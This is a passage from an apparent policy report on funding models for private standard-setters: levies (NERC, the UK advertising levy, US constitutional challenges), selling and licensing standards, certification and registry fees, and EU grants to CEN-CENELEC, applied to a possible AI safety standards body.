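Of these bodies, NERC most resembles an international standard-setter with compulsory income. The American and Canadian grids are connected, so a failure in one country can spread to the other. This happened in August 2003, when about 50 million people lost power. NERC's reliability standards had been voluntary. In 2005 Congress made them mandatory in the United States and allowed NERC to charge for its work there, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

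FERC has no authority in Canada, where electricity is mainly a provincial matter, so no single law covers both countries. NERC instead uses a shared formula, dividing most of its costs among areas in proportion to their net energy for load, which is roughly the electricity their customers use plus transmission losses. US law secures the payments in the United States, and provincial laws and agreements secure them in Canada. Some provinces monitor compliance themselves, and NERC credits them for the work it does not have to do.

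This arrangement works with two countries that depend on the same power grid. A utility cannot easily leave the grid, and neither government can protect its own customers without the other's cooperation. Getting a hundred countries to adopt matching rules would take far longer, and most would have less to lose by refusing.

FERC also approved the 2026 budgets of NERC and its regional partners, and waived NERC's usual rules on the use of penalty money, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*. In the American Public Power Association's *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), three groups representing public utilities complain that NERC's charges will rise from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million in 2029. NERC plans annual increases of 10.3% from 2027 to 2029, which implies a charge of about $114 million in 2026. The groups want NERC to keep the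 increases just below 10%, postpone lower-priority work, and show measurable results from new spending. They do not oppose the levy, and their modest requests suggest that compulsory payers have little bargaining power.

They also asked how growing demand, particularly from computing, will change the bills. When the total is fixed, an area's share rises if its demand grows faster than demand elsewhere. For example, if an area using 10 of 100 units attracts data centres and doubles its use while the others stay the same, its share rises from 10% to about 18%. Its existing customers may then pay more unless the data centres bear the increase.

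### The levy on British advertising

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a private regulator, rules on complaints about advertisements in the United Kingdom. Since the mid-1970s it has relied on a levy of 0.1% of advertising spending. The ASA's *Our funding* explains that the media agencies that buy space for advertisers add the levy to their invoices automatically. They pass the money to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof) or its broadcasting counterpart, Basbof. Royal Mail collects a separate 0.2% levy on direct mail.

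Advertisers may refuse to pay the levy. Neither the ASA nor the two finance boards know which advertisers pay, so the ASA cannot favour a payer or punish a firm that opted out. Its rules apply to advertisers whether or not they pay. This anonymity also means that nobody at the ASA can approach the non-payers or say how many there are.

The ASA's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) records £11.1 million from Asbof and Basbof, out of total income of £12.6 million. The £11.1 million includes some direct contributions from online platforms, so the levy raised less than that. Income from the two boards grew by 5% during the year, while the ASA's costs grew by 10%. Other income, mostly from digital platforms, rose sharply and covered much of the difference, but the ASA still made a small loss.

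Others have copied the method. ISBA, the British advertisers' trade body, modelled a second levy on the ASA's to pay for a system that measures advertising audiences. Its *Origin FAC Guidelines for Advertisers and Agencies 2024* (2024) describes a charge of 0.1% on media bought through agencies. Australian media agencies collect 0.05% for that country's advertising regulator, according to AANA's *The Media Levy*.

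A serious weakness of the British levy is that it often isn't collected on online advertising, which now accounts for about three-quarters of UK advertising spending. Many businesses buy online advertising directly from platforms such as Google, without an agency to add the levy to the invoice. British advertising has doubled in size since 2019, but much of the growth has been in sales without the levy. Google has offered some of its direct advertisers an opt-in version since 2016, but this is much less effective than adding the levy by default and letting businesses opt out.

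In 2026 Asbof set up a taskforce to design a replacement, and Google and Meta provided extra money in the meantime, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*. In *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry*, Stephen Woodford, head of the Advertising Association, calls for a "fair, stable, index-linked funding model" to last ten years. Asbof also wants the large platforms to collect a levy from advertisers who buy from them directly, which would restore the old principle of collecting at the point of sale. Until the platforms do so, the ASA depends increasingly on contributions from a few named companies whose advertisements it regulates, without the anonymity that protects it under the agency levy.

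### Whether a levy needs a state

The American cases suggest that a private body cannot impose a levy without a state behind it. The argument has three premises:

1. A levy covers every firm in a class, including firms that would rather not pay.
2. A firm that would rather not pay will do so only if refusing would cost it more.
3. Only a state, or someone acting with its authority, can make refusal cost more than payment for every firm in the class.

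If all three are true, a private body that acts alone can ask for money but cannot impose a levy.

The British case fits the first premise in a weak sense, because the 0.1% formula covers every advertiser but none has a duty to pay. If "levy" means only a compulsory charge, the conclusion is true largely by definition. The practical question is whether a formula can raise dependable money across an industry without a law requiring payment.

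The second premise still holds, but when the levy is small, companies will refuse it only if refusing takes very little effort. An advertiser that spends £100,000 through an agency pays a levy of £100. To avoid it, someone has to notice the line on the invoice, ask the agency to remove it, and perhaps explain why. Many firms probably decide that £100 is not worth the trouble. A company whose finance department checks every bill would not pay a £100,000 levy out of the same inertia.

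The third premise is too strong as a general claim. A private exchange could refuse to list a company that did not pay, and a nuclear operator that leaves INPO can lose its insurance, though that threat depends partly on federal law. British media agencies apply far less pressure, adding the charge but still serving clients who decline it. The premise is right about "every firm", though, because the agencies cannot charge businesses that do not use them.

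The state also has a role in British advertising. Ofcom, the communications regulator, shares the regulation of broadcast advertising with the ASA, and consumer law backs many of the rules. Advertisers also have reason to keep the ASA solvent, since a government regulator might otherwise replace it. But the state does not seem to intervene in the levy. In response to a request for recent letters between Ofcom and the heads of the ASA, Asbof and Basbof about the levy, Ofcom said it held none (*Communications with ASA, Asbof and Basbof*).

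A private body can therefore collect a levy without a law behind it if the charge is small and most of the trade passes through a few intermediaries that are willing to add it. The body cannot force firms to pay, and if the trade moves to new intermediaries, it has to negotiate with them too. National voluntary levies for the IFRS Foundation cannot force firms to pay either, and Germany's list of payers is incomplete.

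### The American constitutional objection

A law can solve the problem of refusal, but in the United States it raises the question of whether Congress may give a private body such powers. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that it may not. He relies on the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which requires the president, sometimes with the Senate's consent, or another authorised official to appoint the officers who exercise significant federal power. FINRA's staff examine brokers, enforce federal securities law and write rules, but nobody appointed them in that way, so Morgan concludes that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. His organisation made the same case in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, so he is an advocate in the dispute.

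A related objection rests on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of it. Courts have taken this objection seriously without accepting the whole attack on self-regulation. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm before any public official looked at the case. The court did not decide whether FINRA's staff need constitutional appointments, and it let the disciplinary hearing continue.

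In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a levy on telephone companies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The companies must pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its taxing power to the FCC, which had then given it to the private company. The Court rejected both claims by six votes to three. It held that Congress had given the FCC adequate guidance, even without fixing a maximum sum, and that the private company only advised and administered while the FCC made the final decision.

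Defenders of bodies like FINRA similarly reply that FINRA assists a public agency and does not replace it. The SEC can reject or change FINRA's rules and examines its budget, and brokers can appeal its penalties to the SEC and then to a court. Defenders add that the Appointments Clause governs federal officers, and employees of a private corporation do not hold federal office. Morgan answers that FINRA's work matters more than its legal form, since it enforces federal law even though it is a private corporation. *Alpine* gives that answer some support where the SEC's review would come too late to help.

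A court might repair such a body without abolishing it, as the Supreme Court did in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* in 2010. The Court struck down rules that made it too hard to remove the audit board's members, but left the board and its funding in place.

The objection is weakest against a body such as the FASB, which writes standards and does not punish anyone. The SEC decides whether to recognise its standards, and the statute caps its fee at a budget that the SEC reviews. The objection is strongest against a private body that can close a business on its own authority. Congress can reduce the legal risk by requiring an agency to approve fees and review serious penalties before they take effect. But an agency that must approve a levy can also cut it, as the SEC did with the PCAOB's, so reducing the legal risk this way may make the standard-setter less independent of the government.

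## Income from selling standards, licences and certification

Earned revenue is income that a standard-setter gets by selling documents, permissions, certificates or services. Customers pay because they want the item, so the body doesn't have to rely on goodwill or a law that requires payment. This works only if the body can withhold the item from those who don't pay.

| What the body sells | Who usually pays | What non-payers go without | Examples |
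|---|---|---|---|
| The text of a standard | Companies, engineers, libraries | A lawful copy | ISO, IEC |
| A licence to use it in other products | Publishers, software firms, manufacturers | The right to reproduce the text or use the technology | IFRS Foundation, HDMI |
| Certification or a label | Companies that want to prove they comply | The certificate or logo | Marine Stewardship Council, Forest Stewardship Council |
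| An entry in a registry | Anyone who needs a unique name or number | A name or number that others recognise | GLEIF, ICANN |

### Selling the text

National members sell ISO's standards in their own countries and pay it a royalty. These royalties came to CHF 14.9 million in 2024, and ISO made another CHF 7.0 million from its own sales. Together, royalties and direct sales provided 44% of its revenue, almost as much as membership fees. ISO's online store listed about 25,700 documents, so the average document earned it roughly CHF 850 that year. A few standards sell far better, but selling standards mainly suits bodies with a very large catalogue.

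The IEC depends on sales slightly more. In 2025 it took in CHF 29.3 million from sales and royalties, passed 40% to its national members, and kept CHF 17.2 million, or 48% of its operating income. Its own web store sold 21% fewer publications in 2025 than in 2021, while royalties from resellers rose by 31%, according to IEC figures. Resellers often sell subscriptions to whole collections, so companies may be replacing single purchases with subscriptions. The IEC cannot market its standards aggressively, because it would be competing with its own members.

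Charging for access to a standard can reduce compliance with it. The price of a document matters little to a large manufacturer, but it may well deter a student, a small firm or a journalist checking a company's claims, especially since standards often refer to other standards that the reader must also buy. Selling standards also gives a body a financial reason to publish new editions, even when the old ones don't need replacing.

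### Court rulings on free access

The case for free access is strongest when a law refers to a standard, because people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit that publishes legal documents online, has fought for free access in Europe and the United States.

Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the standards bodies' interest in selling them.

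The ruling concerned access to documents the Commission holds. The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright, and it did not stop national bodies from selling them. The Court's reasoning would make it hard for the Commission to refuse a request for EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. ISO and the IEC have since gone to the General Court to challenge the Commission's release of standards based on their texts.

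The American case began in 2013, when three standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards online. They were ASTM (which writes standards for materials and products), the National Fire Protection Association, and ASHRAE (a society of heating and cooling engineers). In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting a standard for non-commercial purposes is fair use once a law has incorporated it. Like the European court, it left open whether such standards keep their copyright.

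The American judges also considered whether free posting had reduced the three bodies' income. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, yet the bodies could not produce an economic analysis showing harm to their sales, and ASTM's sales had risen. One likely reason for the lack of evident harm is that laws often refer to an old edition, while engineers want the current one. The bodies had updated all the standards at issue in the appeal.

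A later case tested whether a business, rather than a charity, could publish standards without the standards body's permission. UpCodes, a start-up, publishes building codes and the standards they incorporate, and makes money from related services. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused ASTM's request for a preliminary injunction, finding that UpCodes would probably succeed with a fair use defence. ASTM appealed. A commercial publisher threatens a standards body's sales more than a charity does, because it can afford to make the documents searchable and convenient for professionals.

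Standards bodies have also asked the US Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep copyright in a standard that a law incorporates, provided they let the public read it online for free. They could still charge for copies that customers can download, print or share. The bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in a House vote in July 2024, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025.

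The rulings have not yet caused a visible fall in income. The IEC's net income from sales and royalties rose by 7% in 2025, the first full year after the European judgment. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) reported that ISO's net result for 2025 was CHF 3.6 million, about CHF 0.5 million better than forecast. But most ISO and IEC standards have no role in EU law, and asking the Commission for a copy is less convenient than buying one. The IEC still puts free standards first in its list of business risks.

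### Licensing the use of a standard

A licence lets the buyer do more with a standard than read it, such as translate it, copy it into software or use technology it describes. Such licences provide most of the IFRS Foundation's earned revenue. They suit a standard that is free to read, because the body can still charge companies that build products from it.

Copyright protects the wording of a standard but not the methods it describes, so a company that follows a safety procedure without copying the text would owe the author nothing. Bodies that charge for following a standard usually rely on patents or trademarks as well. Manufacturers that put HDMI sockets in televisions, for example, pay an annual fee and a royalty of 15 cents per device, which falls to 5 cents if they display the HDMI logo. The discount makes the logo more common, which helps consumers recognise it.

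### Labels on fish and wood

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a charity in London, sets standards for sustainable fishing and owns the blue label on certified seafood. MSC's *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood* shows income of £36.9 million in the year to March 2026, 93% of it from licensing the label to brands. Fisheries pay independent assessors, not the MSC, to examine them.

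According to the MSC, royalties start at 0.5% of the wholesale value of a company's labelled products and fall to 0.3% for sales above £40 million. Companies also pay an annual fee of £200 to £4,000, depending on how much labelled seafood they trade. A brand with £8 million of labelled sales therefore owes £40,000 in royalties and a £4,000 annual fee, which together come to 0.55% of those sales.

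A label is worth paying for only if shoppers recognise it, and building that recognition is expensive. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) spent about £11 million, 31% of its budget, on education and awareness, and another 23% on policy and maintaining the standard. After almost three decades, 53% of the seafood consumers it surveyed recognised the label.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies responsibly managed forests and the products made from them, gets most of its income from annual certification fees. FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show that these fees provided 86% of its $81.0 million revenue in 2024. A subsidiary that checks the certifiers provided another 10%, and memberships and related fees brought in only $290,000.

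FSC's fee depends on all the forest products a company sells, including uncertified ones. FSC's *Frequently Asked Questions AAF Policy V3-1* (2022) explains that this turnover represents the potential value a company could gain from certification. Each company belongs to a size class and pays

fee = base fee + (turnover above the class minimum ÷ $1 million) × variable rate.

FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2023) gives the 2024 rates. A manufacturer with $60 million of forest-product sales was in the class that starts at $25 million, with a base fee of $3,114.26 and a variable rate of $33.72. It owed

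$3,114.26 + (35 × $33.72) = $4,294.46,

which FSC rounds up to $4,295, or 0.007% of turnover. A trader that buys and sells wood without processing it would have owed $1,291. Forest owners pay by the hectare, at rates from a hundredth of a cent for conservation areas to two cents for plantations, and small and community-run forests can be exempt.

Certifiers collect FSC's annual administration fee along with their own charges. If a certifier lets a client's data go out of date, FSC can calculate the fee as if the client belonged to the next class up, which gives the certifier a reason to report promptly. FSC can also raise the fee each year with global inflation, and its *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025) announced a 5.7% increase for 2026. The IFRS Foundation, by contrast, has to ask each contributor separately for an inflation increase.

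The money has made FSC fairly secure. Its net assets grew from $14 million at the end of 2014 to $56 million ten years later, enough to cover about nine months of costs. But earned revenue can be taxed, unlike most donations. FSC recorded a tax expense of $5.7 million in 2024 on a pre-tax surplus of $7.4 million.

### When more passes bring in more money

A certifier that earns a royalty on every approved product has a financial reason to approve more of them. Suppose it charges 0.5% on £1 billion of annual sales, earning £5 million a year. A stricter standard that excluded a fifth of those sales would reduce its income by £1 million a year. To make up the loss, the remaining brands would have to sell 25% more labelled goods. The stricter label might eventually attract enough new customers for that, but the certifier would lose income in the meantime.

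The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) earns royalties when certified fish enters the supply chain (MSC 2025). It has faced something close to a choice between keeping its standard unchanged and keeping the confidence of the fisheries that supply this fish. MSC (2025) lists among its main risks a "significant adverse reaction" by many fisheries to the third version of the standard, released in 2023. The MSC responded with a temporary exemption, called a derogation, and with targeted revisions intended to restore the fisheries' confidence.

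Outsiders cannot tell from the revisions alone whether the MSC was responding to evidence or to the prospect of losing income. A charity with no financial stake might also revise requirements that fisheries found unworkable, because a standard that hardly any fishery accepts would protect few fish. The MSC has also refused certification when doing so cost it income. North-east Atlantic mackerel lost its certified status in 2019 because the countries fishing it could not agree to limit their catches, and 39 fisheries were under suspension in March 2026, compared with 624 that held certificates.

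A body can reduce the conflict of interest by changing how it calculates its fees. The MSC earns more whenever a company labels more fish. FSC's fee for an existing client stays the same when the client certifies a larger share of its products, so FSC has less to gain from approving more of them. It would still lose the whole fee if the client gave up its certificate.

Independent assessors do not remove the conflict either, because the companies they assess usually choose and pay them. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under this system, auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those hired by factories, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how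 much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

Reserves help a standard-setter refuse an important client. The MSC aims to hold enough to cover 9 to 12 months of spending, partly because fisheries can lose their certificates, and in March 2025 it held slightly more than 12 months' worth. It may need that much, because Alaska pollock alone accounts for nearly a tenth of the catch in its programme.

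### Registries that charge for names and numbers

A registry keeps a list of unique entries. People pay to be listed because others consult the list, and a rival list would be of little use until everyone switched to it.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a registry of 20-character codes that identify companies in financial transactions. The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, founded it in 2014 after the 2008 financial crisis showed how hard it was to tell which companies owed money to whom. Separate organisations issue the codes, charge companies for them and pay GLEIF $11 a year for each one, according to GLEIF's *Payments* (2025).

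GLEIF covered its initial costs by borrowing from the issuers that would later pay it. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, reported that the issuers provided credits that worked as short-term loans, which GLEIF was to repay with interest. A new registry can borrow this way if its backers expect it to attract customers, and GLEIF's backers had good reason to expect this because regulators were planning to require the codes.

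GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records fee revenue of $18.6 million, 15% more than in 2024, and a small operating loss. At $11 per code, that revenue covers about 1.7 million codes, although nearly 3 million were active, probably because many companies stop renewing their codes once they have them. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a renewal rate of 57%, almost exactly the share of active codes that the revenue covers. A lapsed code still identifies the company, so a registry has trouble charging for it every year.

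Regulators can raise the renewal rate by requiring a current code, and they also help bring in new customers. In May 2025, for example, the Bank of England began requiring the codes for payments between financial institutions through CHAPS, Britain's system for large payments.

ICANN, a non-profit in California that coordinates the internet's domain names, earns much more from small charges. Companies that run generic domains such as .com or .shop need a contract with ICANN, as do the registrars that sell names to the public. Under the usual contract, the operator of a domain pays a fixed fee of about $25,000 a year and, for all but the smallest domains, about 25 cents per name. Registrars pay about another 20 cents per name. These fees provide most of ICANN's annual income of roughly $145 million. In 2026, ICANN also charged $227,000 for each application to run a new domain, to recover the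 cost of assessing it.

The operators of national domains such as .de and .uk have no such contract and contribute to ICANN voluntarily. They pay only around $2 million a year in total, although they manage nearly two-fifths of the world's domain names. They use less of ICANN's policy work than operators of generic domains do, so an equal charge per name would be hard to justify, but the difference in payment is far larger than any plausible difference in benefit.

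A registry can also fund free standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that carry email and web pages, and anyone can read and use them without charge. It does not pay the people who write them, so it needs only about $10 million a year. Part of this comes from meeting fees and sponsors. Its largest funder is the Internet Society, a non-profit that controls the .org domain registry and receives tens of millions of dollars a year from it.

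People who register a .org name therefore help to pay for protocols that everybody uses. Charging for domain names solves the IETF's free-rider problem, but makes the IETF depend on the owner of a single asset. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion, and planned to invest the money as an endowment. Charities feared higher prices, California's attorney general objected, and ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020. The Internet Society kept its income from .org, but the attempted sale showed how valuable such a registry can become and how little say the users of the free standards have over it.

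### What an AI safety body could sell

Selling copies of its standards would be a poor way to fund an AI safety standards body. If 200 developers, auditors, insurers and agencies each bought 20 standards at $300 apiece, the body would earn $1.2 million, and would have to publish new editions before it could sell to them again. Subscriptions would bring in steadier income and suit standards that change every few months. But a paywall would keep out academics and journalists who might notice that a standard was too weak. If legislation referred to the standards, courts might require free public access to them anyway.

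One promising use of licensing would be for the body to charge approved auditors for access to secret test questions, while publishing its test methods for free. Some safety tests need secret questions because developers who had seen them could train a model to pass. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to discover that the questions were badly chosen, so the body would need to let some independent researchers see them.

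Certification fits the costs of testing best, because both rise with each new model. If writing and maintaining standards costs *W* a year, and the body carries out *N* rounds of tests at a cost of *T* each, it can cover everything by charging

fee per round = *T* + *W* / *N*.

With *W* at $4 million, *N* at 20 and *T* at $1 million, each round would cost the developer $1.2 million. If a developer responsible for a quarter of the rounds left, the fee would have to rise only to about $1.27 million, because the body would also have less testing to do. These figures are illustrative, but they show why losing a testing customer hurts a budget less than losing a member that pays the same amount.

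The body should charge before each test and keep the money whatever the result, so that it earns nothing extra by passing a model. A profit on retests, however, would reward it for failing models. A more serious problem is that even with fees that favour neither result, a developer can stop submitting models if it dislikes the results. If the body had six customers paying equal amounts, losing one would remove a sixth of its income. Leaving would be harder if a law, insurer or large buyer required the certificate and did not accept one from a more lenient certifier.

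Such a certificate would need little advertising, because its main audience would be a few hundred regulators, insurers and corporate buyers who can read a technical report. A consumer label would require spending on public awareness similar to the MSC's, and shoppers would struggle to judge what it meant for a chatbot that changes every month.

A registry of frontier models would have too few entries to rely on small charges. To raise as much as GLEIF by registering 100 models a year, it would have to charge $186,000 per model. Frontier developers could afford that, but it would be closer to a levy on a handful of companies than a registration fee. A registry of businesses that deploy AI agents could have millions of customers paying a few dollars each. These businesses would need a reason to register, such as banks or websites refusing to deal with unidentified agents, and the body would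 have to build that demand before the fees could fund safety standards.

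## Public money given to private standard-setters

A new standard-setter has few members to charge and no certificates to sell, but a government may want its standards enough to pay for them through delegated public funding. The European Union has a well-developed system for this, though the sums are small. In 2025 the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a group of four neighbouring countries, committed about €8.3 million to CEN and CENELEC, which write standards on subjects ranging from toys to AI. The EU's share was about 95%.

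### Grants, contracts and gifts

Suppose a ministry wants a common method for testing whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon. It could ask the legislature to make developers pay a standards body (statutory financing). It could buy the method through procurement, where suppliers compete for the contract and the ministry decides whether the product meets its specification. It could donate to a standards body and let the body choose its own work. Or it could use delegated public funding, where the ministry names the task, taxpayers pay, and the body's experts decide what the standard says.

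A grant for a single document can look much like procurement. But a customer who dislikes the result can send it back, whereas a ministry that has delegated the work can usually only decline to use it.

Public support comes in four main forms, which leave a body exposed in different ways if they end.

| Form | What the body receives | If the support ends |
|---|---|---|
| Operating grant | Money towards salaries, rent and other running costs | The body must cut staff or find other income |
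| Payment for a commissioned standard | A sum for a named task | The body can stop that task and keep the rest of its work |
| Host support | Money, offices or tax relief from a city or state | The body may have to move |
| Help in kind | Staff, testing or computing power | Work stops until the body finds a replacement |

The European Commission's payment to the IFRS Foundation is an operating grant. Host support has a different motive from other forms of public funding, since a city may want the jobs and prestige of an international office regardless of the standards it produces. The ISSB's seed money from Frankfurt and Montreal was partly host support. A host also controls visas, which could matter a good deal to an AI body that needs Chinese and American experts to meet in person.

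In-kind help, like the time of committee experts, often does not appear in a standard-setter's accounts. The body also cannot spend it on anything else, so a government's loan of computing power does not help to pay the rent.

### How the Commission orders a standard

Regulation 1025/2012 sets the rules for European standardisation, including its financing. It recognises three bodies: CEN, CENELEC and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

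1. The Commission drafts a standardisation request, which states what the standards must cover. CEN and CENELEC form a temporary group to comment on the draft and advise their members on whether to accept it.
2. The Commission issues the request, and the bodies have one month to reply. They may refuse, but CEN accepted all 13 requests it received in 2025.
3. A committee writes the standards. Commission officials may attend and explain the law, but they have no vote.
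4. The Commission assesses the finished text and decides whether to publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after publication. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

CEN's members include national bodies from outside the EU, such as Britain's and Turkey's. Under an EU law that took effect in July 2023, CEN and CENELEC count votes on requests twice, once for all members and once for those in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The EU changed how these private bodies take decisions through legislation, which is harder to refuse than a condition in a grant.

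The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and stressed the European Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies write them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it accepts this duty. It also described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity, and said it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

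### What the Commission pays for

The €8.3 million for 2025 consisted of €2.4 million in operating grants and €5.8 million in project grants. The operating grants help run the Brussels office that CEN and CENELEC share. For projects, the two bodies submitted 19 proposals worth €7.1 million and won 16 contracts. About €4.2 million of the project money was for national standards bodies, committees and consultants.

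Only one of the 16 contracts paid for work under a standardisation request. The rest paid for other standards, preparatory research, translation and promotion. The Commission therefore requests many standards without paying anyone specifically to write them. CEN and CENELEC have other reasons to accept these requests. Companies are sure to read a harmonised standard because they can use it to show that they comply with the law, and many would rather help write it than leave the writing to officials.

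The EU's 2026 call for project proposals offered €7.3 million for 17 topics, an average of about €431,000 each, according to EISMEA's *Support to Standardisation activities performed by CEN, CENELEC and ETSI* (2026). One topic was data quality for AI. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the three recognised bodies, could apply, whereas procurement would normally have been open to competitors.

Reserved money can still arrive late or end. The Commission signed the 2025 operating grants on 30 April, a third of the way through the year. The framework agreement for earlier operating grants expired at the end of 2024, and the parties had not signed a new one when CEN wrote its report on 2025. The project grants come from the EU's Single Market Programme. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace that programme with a new one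 for 2028 to 2034, so support for standards must compete with other uses of EU money whenever governments negotiate a long-term budget.

### Why the AI standards were late

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first AI request in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final law. The new request covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. By then, the committee had spent two years working from a request based on an unfinished version of the law.

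By late 2025 the Commission was pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. They allowed some drafts to skip the formal vote, postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, and asked JTC 21 to set up small groups to finish the drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that these groups would consist of experts who were already active. This is a sensible way to save time, but it favours organisations that could afford to take part from the start.

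It is hard to say how much faster the work would have gone with more money. Full-time editors could have turned comments into new drafts more quickly, but several hundred experts would still have had to agree on what human oversight requires, and the work would still have had to wait for legislators to settle the law.

Most of the cost falls on the experts' employers. As an illustration, if 300 experts each gave 20 days a year at €600 a day, their employers would contribute €3.6 million a year, which is 1.5 times the operating grants for all the work of CEN and CENELEC. This reliance on employers also helps to explain why the Commission could do little to speed up the committee, since it had no authority over most of the people doing the work.

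The Commission also contributes staff time. Seven of its officials are registered as observers and advisers to JTC 21, and five of them work in the AI Office unit that oversees the Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission has often hired outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, but it decided to use its own experts for AI. Finding a legal defect in a draft costs much less than rejecting the finished standard, so this staff time may be some of the most useful public support the committee receives.

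In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, partly to wait for these standards. It had saved money by relying on experts who worked for other employers, but people whom the systems might harm now have to wait longer for legal protection.

### Who can afford to take part

Regulation 1025/2012 gives a special role to four European organisations that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses, and it allows the EU to fund them. They can observe technical committees, join working groups, comment on drafts and submit formal opinions, which committees must consider and answer. CEN received 57 of these opinions in 2025, and 15 were unfavourable.

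A European Commission letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, named several organisations active in the work on AI standards, including the consumer body ANEC, the union confederation ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The European Commission (2025) said that such groups take part much more in the AI standards than in those for other product safety laws. This is encouraging, but a right to attend does not fund the staff these groups need to take part.

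Modest public funding can affect whether consumers are represented in standard-setting. The British government pays the travel and accommodation costs of 50 consumer representatives who sit on standards committees, and supports their training and research. Bulgaria's national standards body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join, but the organisation declined because it could not afford to. Even the British representatives need time to read drafts and prepare comments, which an employee of a large company can do during paid working hours.

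Outsiders cannot easily find out who pays the members of JTC 21. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. The department responsible replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The EU therefore helps fund the system without a record of who else pays for the work on its AI standards.

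The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In April 2026 she asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness, according to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Her November request that the Commission improve transparency came from the same inquiry. Publishing affiliations would cost very little. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had cited data protection and copyright in its reply to the group as reasons for not releasing the committee's minutes.

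### The proposed new regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012. It wants to cut the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies rely on interim documents while a committee finishes the full standard. It would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, academics and civil society. The Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve it.

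Two proposed changes would weaken the position of the three recognised bodies. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the Commission could send some requests to other designated organisations. This might let a specialised AI safety body write standards with legal effect in the EU, although a request would not necessarily include funding. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it issues itself as a fallback.

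The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has argued that common specifications could cover safety and fundamental rights concerns that the AI standards miss. It also suggested a public benchmarking institute to answer questions that JTC 21 avoids. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) is more wary. Its *Common Specifications* warns that using such specifications widely before the reform takes effect could cause fragmentation, and that the copyright questions they raise are unsettled.

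The reform could also reduce the standards bodies' income. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, and the proposal would make these free to read, in line with the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling. National bodies would also have to charge small firms less for taking part. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports the Commission's reply that harmonised standards bring in only a small part of the bodies' revenue and that new digital services could replace it. The Commission also points out that ETSI already gives its standards away. But ETSI collects fees from companies that join it directly, while CEN's members are national bodies, many of which depend on selling standards.

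The Commission expects the reform to save companies about €300 million a year, roughly 36 times what CEN and CENELEC received in grants for 2025. Even if companies save only a quarter of that, they could easily afford to replace the lost sales revenue. But they aren't required to, so the bodies may have to ask governments for more money.

### Testing institutes as suppliers

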